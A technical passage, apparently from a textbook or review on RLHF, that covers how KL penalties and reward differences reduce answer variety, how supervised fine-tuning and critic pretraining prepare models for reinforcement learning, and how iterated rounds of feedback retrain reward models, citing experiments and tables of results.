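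The tendency does appear in experiments, however. In one of the paper's tests, a policy moved across a grid towards two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both early in training with GRPO, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, despite an entropy bonus.

When rewards differ, the training objective favours less varied answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer maximises the expected reward, even if the runner-up is only slightly worse.

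### What the KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes which policy is best. Recall that the optimum of the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$, averaging over the policy's answers and subtracting the penalty gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses in its short proof:

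$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The last KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The odds between any two answers at that optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

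Equally rewarded answers therefore keep their original proportions. In the example, the two good answers would end at about 67% and 33%. The penalty counteracts the drift shown in the table. Once the ratio has grown from 2 to 8, the more common answer's deduction is larger than the rarer one's by $\beta\log 4$, or 0.14 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Even a small difference in reward can greatly reduce variety. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.5 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^5$, or about 148. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap means that only 62% of people would prefer that answer. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal policy chooses the higher-reward one over the other more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized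 Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from the formula for the optimal policy that common settings favor answers with little variety, so a training run that loses variety may be doing what its objective specifies.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It argues that the KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer the reference model can write keeps some probability. But an answer at odds of 1 to 148 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 16 samples. In practice, how much variety is lost depends on the strength of the penalty. In *SuperHF* (2023), which tested a supervised alternative to PPO, a strong KL penalty left the variety of answers almost unchanged and reduced reward only slightly. Real runs also stop before reaching the optimum, so they lose less variety than the formula suggests.

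Preserving the reference model's ratio between good answers can be undesirable, because a good answer that the reference model rarely writes stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good but unlikely answers. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, adding $0.1\log 2$, or about 0.07, to the rarer good answer's reward would make the two good answers equally likely at the optimum. The researchers report more variety without a loss of quality, in both language models and models that design molecules.

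### Paying more for rare answers

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor $\pi_i$ from the gradient by dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency among the answers to a prompt. In the example, the good answers' rewards become 2.5 and 5, and the pushes become 0.2 and 0.6, so the rarer answer now catches up. Training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

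The test used Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and puzzles that have several valid solutions. The model had to propose cause-and-effect diagrams that fit some observations, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial table. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 for any valid solution. All the runs had a KL penalty. The results table shows the share of valid solutions the trained models found with repeated sampling, averaged over five seeds.

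| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, though the 43.9% is the best of 15 combinations of settings, which ranged from 17.6% upwards.

The method would be difficult to apply to human feedback. Two essays are almost never identical, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. A learned reward also has no natural zero, so scores of 1 and 2 are equivalent to scores of 101 and 102. Yet the first pair would give probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2, while the second would make the answers almost equally likely. Sinha and colleagues add that the method does not apply directly to PPO with a critic.

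### When strategies disappear

The narrowing described so far leaves quality intact. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that under verifiable rewards, narrowing can eventually destroy quality too. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that, according to the gradients, training strengthens or weakens together. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched what a person would call different methods.

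Huang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties, sampling 16 solutions per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose and then dropped abruptly under all five recipes. They explain the drop with two theorems. The first is that, under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy per problem. The second is that accuracy collapses when the number of usable strategies falls below a minimum.

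They also propose a warning index. If $v_i$ is the gradient of solution $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's logits, the index is

$$\frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \left\|v_i\right\|^2}$$

The index is about 1 when the solutions are unrelated and reaches 16 when all 16 have the same gradient. The alarm threshold is 1.013. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early in training, long before accuracy fell, so the alarm gives early warning of a fall but little indication of when it will happen.

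Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, has another model write four hints for each problem before training begins. Each hint names a different method. The policy trains with all four, and an extra term in the loss holds back any strategy whose probability grows faster than the others'. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best ordinary recipe. With the hints but not the extra term, it scored no higher than 43.3%, which suggests that the extra term matters. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. On MATH-500, the gain over the best ordinary recipe was 2.5 points.

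The second theorem in the paper assumes that different questions rarely share an answer. That assumption fails on GPQA, one of the paper's tests, because each of its science questions has only four options. A model can therefore lose strategies on GPQA without its accuracy collapsing. Human feedback may be similar, since a chat model that uses one template for every request can keep earning good scores and so lose variety without its reward collapsing.

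### Measurements after preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that training on human preferences can reduce variety. Training with PPO made a model's summaries more alike than supervised fine-tuning did, both for a single text and across different texts. Kirk and Mediratta's slides describe this as a trade-off, because RLHF also generalised better to new inputs.

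In more recent measurements, much of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They did this after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO on preference pairs, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

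| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of their variety on average. The reasoning version's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop. These results show that a policy can lose most of its variety before reinforcement learning starts. They don't measure RLHF itself, because the final stage used no learned reward and AI judges supplied some of the preferences.

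Other recent studies find very strong narrowing in finished models but don't separate the effects of the training stages. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked such models to choose evenly among options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found much less variety after instruction tuning, with larger models generally faring worse than smaller ones. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs vary more than the human text they should match.

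### How much narrowing is a loss?

Preference training is supposed to make bad answers rarer, so a fair comparison of variety should leave out the wrong answers, rambling and unwanted text that a base model produces. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only variety among answers that met a quality standard. They used 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, and their models included Llama 2 chat models trained with PPO. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base or fine-tuned ones. Their good programs were somewhat more alike, but they wrote so many more of them that the total variety was still higher.

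Karouzos and colleagues split the loss in a similar way for tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The rest came from the removal of errors. Stories have no answer key, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they were more formulaic. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on whether the user wants one story or many.

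Some researchers see benefits in narrowing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a penalty designed to keep more of the reference model's variety gave worse results in mathematics, probably because it kept entropy too high. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that narrowing may make a model safer, since a model that often produces text no human would write predicts humans poorly.

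### What later training loses

A policy with little variety in its answers may be satisfactory but hard to improve, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy writes. Suppose the usual answers receive a reward of 1 and a better one would receive 2. If the policy writes the better answer 20% of the time, it appears in 97% of groups of 16 answers, and the gradient on its logit is 0.16. If earlier training has reduced its probability to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 2% of groups and the gradient is 0.001, so training rarely strengthens it even though the reward model would score it higher.

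Loss of variety also makes new human feedback less useful. Labellers comparing two nearly identical answers can't express a preference for an alternative that neither contains, so the next reward model learns little about it. Repeated rounds of feedback can therefore be ineffective.

The Olmo results fit this account. DPO changed the chat version's variety considerably but hardly changed the reasoning version's, which fine-tuning had already narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the reasoning version usually wrote, which produced small gradients. The two versions were trained on different preference data, so this is an interpretation.

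The loss can be partly reversed. Fine-tuning the already narrowed reasoning version into the chat version, using text from a wider range of sources, restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This text came from outside the policy, so it could include answers that the policy had almost stopped producing.

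## Preparing the models before reinforcement learning begins

At the first reinforcement learning update, the policy may not yet write usable answers, and the critic may not yet predict how they will score. The oldest kind of staged training in RLHF prepares both models before the policy starts learning from rewards. Supervised fine-tuning prepares the policy. To prepare the critic, engineers freeze the policy, use it to generate answers, and train only the critic to predict their scores. Many recipes skip this second step, called critic pretraining.

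### What supervised fine-tuning supplies

A base model given the prompt "How do I reset my router?" may add three more questions, as if it were continuing a list from a help forum. If it answers the question only 1% of the time, a batch of 128 samples contains about one answer, and nearly all of the update comes from comparing non-answers with each other. After supervised fine-tuning, almost every sample is an attempt at an answer, so the update comes mostly from comparing good answers with poor ones.

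The reward model adds a second difficulty, because its scores for forum lists are little better than guesses. An unprepared policy starts far from the answers the reward model was trained on, whereas an overoptimised policy gradually drifts away from them.

In theory, the penalised reward doesn't need a supervised start if the reward model ranks real answers above rambling, a kind of text it wasn't trained on. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the base model serves as the reference, and a real answer scores one point more than rambling. The best policy then favours real answers by about 220 to 1, even though the base model favours rambling by 99 to 1. If the reward model gets the ranking wrong, the KL penalty doesn't correct the error, because it deducts nothing for text that the base model already writes often.

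Zheng and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning is necessary by running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had not gone through it. The run failed even with their improved recipe, which includes a KL penalty and limits on the rewards. The policy's language ability got much worse, and its answers earned lower rewards than those of the fine-tuned model. Its perplexity and KL divergence were so far from those of the other runs that the paper plots them on a separate axis.

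They also observed that in a successful run with the KL penalty, answer quality improved significantly while the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model stayed close to zero. This helps explain the failure. In the successful run, PPO was making small changes to a model that could already hold a conversation. Teaching a base model to do that requires a much larger change, and the policy would have to make it using scores that are least reliable at the beginning.

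### What critic pretraining supplies

Zheng and colleagues also compared two ways to initialise the critic. One copied the reward model, and the other copied the fine-tuned language model and added a new, randomly initialised output layer. Both versions ended with similar results and differed mainly early in the run, which suggests that PPO can train a usable critic from either start.

Pretraining the critic until its prediction error was close to zero made the first phase of reinforcement learning smoother. The researchers recommend this in place of a learning-rate warm-up, which starts with tiny updates and gradually enlarges them. A warm-up limits the damage from wrong advantages, but in their set-up it also slowed the critic's learning, so the critic took longer to correct its errors. Pretraining lets the critic learn at full speed while the policy stays fixed. Their evidence consists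 of training curves, which show a steadier run but not necessarily a better final model.

The benefit was much larger in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which traced a collapse in answer length to critics copied from reward models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They had already used a few dozen supervised examples to train the policy to write out its reasoning before the answer. To pretrain the critic, they sampled answers from this fixed policy and set $\lambda$ to 1, so every token's target was the reward its answer received. The table gives AIME scores with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

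| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate values of $\lambda$ for policy and critic | 41.9% |

(The paper's introduction claims a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher figure comes from a run with twice the context.)

The gain from 5.6% to 29.4% may overstate the effect of pretraining, because $\lambda$ seems to have changed too. Three of the four test scores for the 29.4% run are identical to those of a run in which the policy and the critic both used $\lambda = 1$, whereas plain PPO used 0.95. Changing $\lambda$ alone can make a large difference. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly as well at 1.

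A cleaner comparison varied only the length of the critic's pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. The researchers attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting, though scores on the other tests hardly changed. They also report that answers no longer got shorter once they pretrained the critic, which is the most direct evidence that the preparation worked.

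During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret this as the critic first learning the general range of the scores, then learning which tokens tend to lead to better answers. Normalising the advantages within each batch can largely correct an error in the overall range, but it can't replace what the critic learns about tokens. Stopping pretraining after the quick drop would therefore miss most of the benefit.

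Answer length may explain why the starting critic mattered a lot here but little for Zheng and colleagues. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for a token depends mostly on the critic's predictions for roughly the next 20 tokens. Information about the final reward therefore moves back through the answer about 20 tokens per round, taking 15 rounds for a 300-token answer and 400 for one of 8,000 tokens. These counts are rough, because a network adjusts its predictions for many positions at once, but they suggest that a critic can recover from a bad start before the policy has changed much if answers are short, and may not if they are long.

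Pretraining protects only the beginning of a run, because the critic still has to keep up as the policy changes.

### A supervised start for tool use

A policy can also stop following the required format. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found this in small models trained to use software tools. The tasks came from a test called BFCL-V3, where a model might have to book a flight and then retrieve the invoice over several turns of conversation. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 if the model completed the whole conversation correctly and 0 otherwise. The models trained with GRPO on 300 questions.

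When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went straight into reinforcement learning, its reward often dropped suddenly and its KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. The problem began with control tokens, which the surrounding software uses to detect where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. At first the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. Then stray control tokens appeared within ordinary sentences. By the end, most outputs consisted of a token that opens a tool call followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

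Supervised training on correct tool use prevented this collapse, possibly in part because it gave GRPO more to learn from. A question produces no update when all eight of the model's attempts at it fail. The original model succeeded on 3.5% of test questions, so if all questions were equally hard, it would fail all eight attempts on about 75% of them. The supervised model succeeded on 16.75%, which lowers that share to about 23%. The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to keep the model's format intact.

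The table shows the average scores at the end of training. In the last two rows, supervised training and reinforcement learning alternated throughout the run.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Supervised only | 16.75% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0% |
| Alternating, with correct solutions to questions the model had failed | 20.0% | 23.25% |
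| Alternating, with written analyses of the model's attempts as well | 25.75% | 19.5% |

The supervised start made reinforcement learning stable for Qwen2.5, but the reinforcement learning stage added only half a percentage point. For part of the run, Qwen3 did better with a supervised start than without one, but then it collapsed completely. A checkpoint saved before the collapse would have been better than the final model.

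Hao and colleagues blame a mismatch in format. Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and switching this off requires an empty placeholder where the reasoning would go. Their reinforcement learning prompts contained the placeholder, but their supervised examples did not. This explanation is plausible, and their comparison of runs with and without the placeholder supports it. But it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3 also fell to 1.5% without a supervised stage to cause a mismatch.

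Supervised training before reinforcement learning preserved Qwen2.5's ability to call tools in the training format but left it unable to use the different format of a second test, ACEBench. Qwen2.5 scored 26.0% on ACEBench before any training and 24.75% after the reinforcement learning that had ruined its performance on BFCL-V3. The model could therefore still call tools, although the collapse had hidden this ability in the training format. After supervised training, with or without reinforcement learning, it scored 0%. When the researchers converted ACEBench to the training format, the model with only supervised training scored 24.1%, and the one with only reinforcement learning scored 0%.

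### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence against the need for this stage. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning, using verifiable rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek adds that supervised examples can limit a model, because human solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that help a model reason.

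Ordinary pretraining had already given the base model much of what supervised fine-tuning gives a weaker model, though. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. A model that solves 15.6% of the problems will produce at least one correct solution in about 93% of groups of 16, again assuming the problems are equally difficult.

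DeepSeek nevertheless gave the next model, R1, a supervised start, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, rather than to prevent instability. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation as "primarily product-driven". The training data for this stage came from R1-Zero, which had no supervised start itself. The company collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer them, and kept correct and readable solutions. Human annotators and another language model then rewrote these in a more natural style.

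R1 went through two rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for mathematics, following precise instructions (IF-Eval), and chat quality judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard).

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after the supervised start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
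| After supervised training on a wider mix of data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The supervised start produced a much better assistant than R1-Zero, but one that was worse at mathematics. Later stages made up the difference on some mathematics tests but not all. On problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the finished R1 scored 78.8%. The two models differ in more than the supervised start, so it may not account for the whole gap.

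Only the final stage resembles RLHF, because it included reward models trained on ranked answers. DeepSeek used them for just the last 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024, argues that such rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had given the model a solid foundation in reasoning. DeepSeek itself was concerned that policies increasingly exploit a learned reward as training continues, which is a reason to keep the stage short regardless of what comes before it.

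### Which runs need this stage

The failed run by Zheng and colleagues and the successful R1-Zero run used base models of different ability and different kinds of reward. Ability matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, suggests that reasoning training became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards. But when reinforcement learning becomes practical also depends on the task. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning on unfinished versions of it, using mathematics problems with verifiable answers. Reinforcement learning worked very early in pretraining and often matched supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, choosing suitable pretraining data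 helped more than making the model larger.

Where a run does need supervised examples, more training on them isn't always better. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* reports that the fine-tuned version with the best test score often isn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning, because it has moved too far from the base model. The paper recommends using the variety of the model's answers, measured by their entropy or by how much their wording overlaps, to decide when to stop fine-tuning. This is consistent with the Olmo measurements of how much variety supervised fine-tuning can remove.

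The kind of reward matters because an answer key grades unusual solutions as reliably as ordinary ones, while a reward model does not. This is a reason to keep supervised fine-tuning before RLHF even when the base model is capable. If the base model was trained on enough chatbot conversations, its answers may already be close to those the reward model was trained on, and a short supervised stage might be enough. R1-Zero doesn't test this because its training didn't use a learned reward. Among these experiments, only Zheng's removed supervised fine-tuning from a run with a learned reward, and it used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

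The evidence supports treating supervised fine-tuning as necessary when the reward is learned and the base model rarely answers the question. It is optional when rewards are verifiable and the base model already succeeds some of the time, and the main reasons to include it then are to make answers readable and their format reliable. Critic pretraining applies only to algorithms with a critic, such as PPO. It adds little work beyond having the policy write extra answers, and the case for it is strongest when those answers are long.

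## Repeated rounds of feedback and retraining

Preparing the policy and the critic makes the start of a run safer, but it does not keep the reward model up to date. The reward model was trained on the starting model's answers, and the policy soon writes different kinds of answers. In iterated RLHF, which is mainly a remedy for overoptimisation, people compare these new answers, and engineers retrain the reward model on the comparisons before training the policy again.

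Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop as an algorithm. It begins with a supervised policy $\pi_0$, and round $k$ has six steps:

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Engineers add these comparisons to those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
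4. They train a new reward model on the resulting data, and may combine it with earlier reward models.
5. They choose where the policy starts, which may be $\pi_0$, $\pi_{k-1}$ or a blend of the two.
6. They train the policy against the reward model to obtain $\pi_k$.

Ordinary RLHF has one round of feedback and training. Its data collection is "offline" because people finish comparing answers before reinforcement learning begins. In continuous online collection, people keep labelling while the policy trains, and the reward model changes during the run. Batched collection alternates between labelling a batch of answers while the policy stays fixed and training the policy against a fixed reward model.

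### Labels from the start of the run only

Evidence for continued feedback predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They collected labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. To test whether the later labels mattered, they trained some agents using only labels from the beginning of the run.

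These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels in these tests, so labelling mistakes can't explain this. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones.

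In the standard set-up, the rate of labelling fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so each doubling of the training time added about the same number of new labels. This gave the agent a reasonable reward model early on and still let the reward model adapt later. For the Atari games, the researchers also trained the reward model for 200 passes through the first labels before the policy began to learn. They wanted to prevent the policy from permanently learning bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

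Collecting feedback continuously caused some instability of its own. The reward changed during the run, so the researchers chose algorithms known to cope with such changes. On the robot tasks they also had to adjust the exploration bonus, since a policy that has settled on one behaviour may not discover that the reward now favours another. Progress also depended on the labellers' working hours. When one contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule, the learning curve for a hopping robot became irregular.

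### Retraining the reward model during a run

Ziegler and colleagues extended continuous label collection to language models. They gathered three-quarters of the labels collected during a run in its first half. They trained the reward model once before the run and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each time, they started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far, while the policy continued from where it was.

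They also rescaled every new reward model the same way as the first. Otherwise a retrained reward model could rank answers as before but score them all 3 points higher, and the critic's predictions would be 3 points too low.

New labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied on positive sentiment (50% to 50%) and nearly tied on vivid description (48% to 52%). On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online model's version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.)

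The advantage on summaries is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In the same table, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, although more labels should not make a model worse. On news articles, the online model scored about 3 points higher on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, but the researchers warn that this gap may be mostly noise. However, the preference for online training appeared on both kinds of text.

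The researchers suggest that the style tasks showed no benefit because they need very little data. The policy also had less room to produce text unlike the reward model's training data, because its answers were short and an adjustable penalty kept it near a target KL divergence. In the summarization tasks, by contrast, the summaries were up to 75 tokens long and the penalty's weight was fixed.

Online collection was hard to run. Labelling, reward learning and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a bug, then return to online training. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

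The labelling company tested its workers by mixing in questions with known answers, which used text from the original model. At first these test questions looked like the others. As training changed the policy's text, the difference became noticeable, so a labeller could in principle have recognised the test questions and answered only those carefully.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting feedback in batches would be a better compromise. Engineers can check each batch thoroughly before using it, and they can work on the reward model separately from the policy.

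### Weekly updates

Bai and colleagues retrained in batches, although they called their method "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers, and then trained new reward models and policies on the old and new data together. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. They wanted more examples of very good answers because the reward model was least reliable at high scores.

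Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones. But the newer policies were trained with about 20% more comparison data and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. One reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of answers by the initial model. Another learned from the same number, split evenly among the initial model, best-of-n sampling from it, and the weekly policies. The researchers trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture.

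This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. It is weaker evidence that repeated rounds themselves help, because only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies. Another third came from best-of-n sampling (usually with 16 answers per prompt), which involves no reinforcement learning. The prompts for reinforcement learning also differed between the two runs. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project too, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which may have made the later comparisons better.

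Comparisons became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons between the initial model's answers, 70% of those between best-of-n answers and 67% of those between the weekly policies' answers. When both answers are good, they differ less in quality, and people probably choose between them less consistently. Each new round may therefore need more labels than the last for the same improvement.

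According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Meta used another kind of repetition for Llama 2 (2023), repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own highest-scoring answers. This method is a stable alternative to PPO with few settings to adjust.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Ziegler's and Bai's groups used human raters, so neither could repeat a whole sequence of rounds many times. Wolf and colleagues did so by replacing the raters with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained with PPO for 6,000 steps. Most versions of the experiment ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

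The researchers varied the three steps of the loop that leave engineers a choice.

| Decision | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | The newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or everything so far | Using everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward model to use | The newest one, the mean or lowest score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to using all the comparisons |
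| Where the policy starts | The supervised model, the previous policy, or a blend of weights | The supervised model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply beyond a distance of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model still had positive gold rewards at that distance, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

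Part of this improvement came from more data. Because all comparisons were pooled, the fourth reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the first had only 1,000. Gao's group had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, so the first round probably started with a very weak reward model. Later rounds should help less if a team begins with 50,000 comparisons.

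A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the sharp fall at high KL divergence, although it had no more data than the first reward model. This version used four seeds instead of eight, but the effect was large. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, which would have shown how much of the pooled version's success came from fresh data.

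Average rewards can hide errors in the highest scores, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. The two distributions were most alike when the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. They became less alike again as the answers moved further from that data, in all four rounds but fastest in the first. This supports the view that the reward model makes errors because the answers differ from its training data. The comparison can miss errors, though, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking individual answers differently.

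### Why comparisons of new answers are worth more

Xiong and colleagues attribute the weakness of offline data to poor coverage. A method that learns from a fixed dataset is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the dataset covers all possible prompts and answers evenly. This is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ different answers of 100 tokens.

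Their theory makes the problem manageable by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features:

$$r(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ are known measurements of an answer, and the reward model has to learn the weights $\theta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives information about a weight only if the two answers differ in the matching feature. If $n$ pairs differ by one unit in a single feature and people choose either answer about equally often, the typical error in that feature's weight is about $2/\sqrt{n}$.

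Suppose one of the features is length, measured in hundreds of words. The starting policy writes answers of similar length, so only 1% of its pairs differ by a hundred words. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy whose answers are 500 words longer, and half of its pairs differ by a hundred words. The table shows how well different sets of comparisons determine the reward for the extra length.

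| Comparisons | Pairs that differ in length | Typical error per 100 words | Typical error for 500 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the starting policy | 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 from the starting policy | 200 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the new one | 600 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

In this example, 1,000 new comparisons reduce the error more than 10,000 additional old ones do. Real reward models are not weighted sums of known features, but the same reasoning may explain why small batches of new data can be so useful and why Wolf's pooled data worked best. A policy that restarts from the supervised model first produces answers like the old ones and later produces answers like the new ones, and the pooled data covers both.

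An engineer who can't collect new comparisons can still allow for the uncertainty. For offline data, Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means using a deliberately low estimate of the reward where the data provides little information. In the example, this would discourage the policy from writing much longer answers even if people liked them, whereas new comparisons could show whether they do.

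New comparisons can show whether people prefer a quality only if the paired answers differ in it. If the new policy always writes 700 words, its pairs can't show whether people would prefer 200. Showing labellers answers from several policies reduces this problem. Ziegler's group measured progress by asking people to choose among two texts from the original model and two from the current one, and added these choices to the reward model's training data. Bai's group collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once because they worried that RLHF reduces the variety of a policy's answers.

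Old and new policies are worth comparing while the new one is only moderately better, because a comparison that is too easy gives little information. In theory, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that people prefer the first answer. If one answer is 4 points better, people choose it 98% of the time, and the comparison gives only a fourteenth as much information as one between equally good answers.

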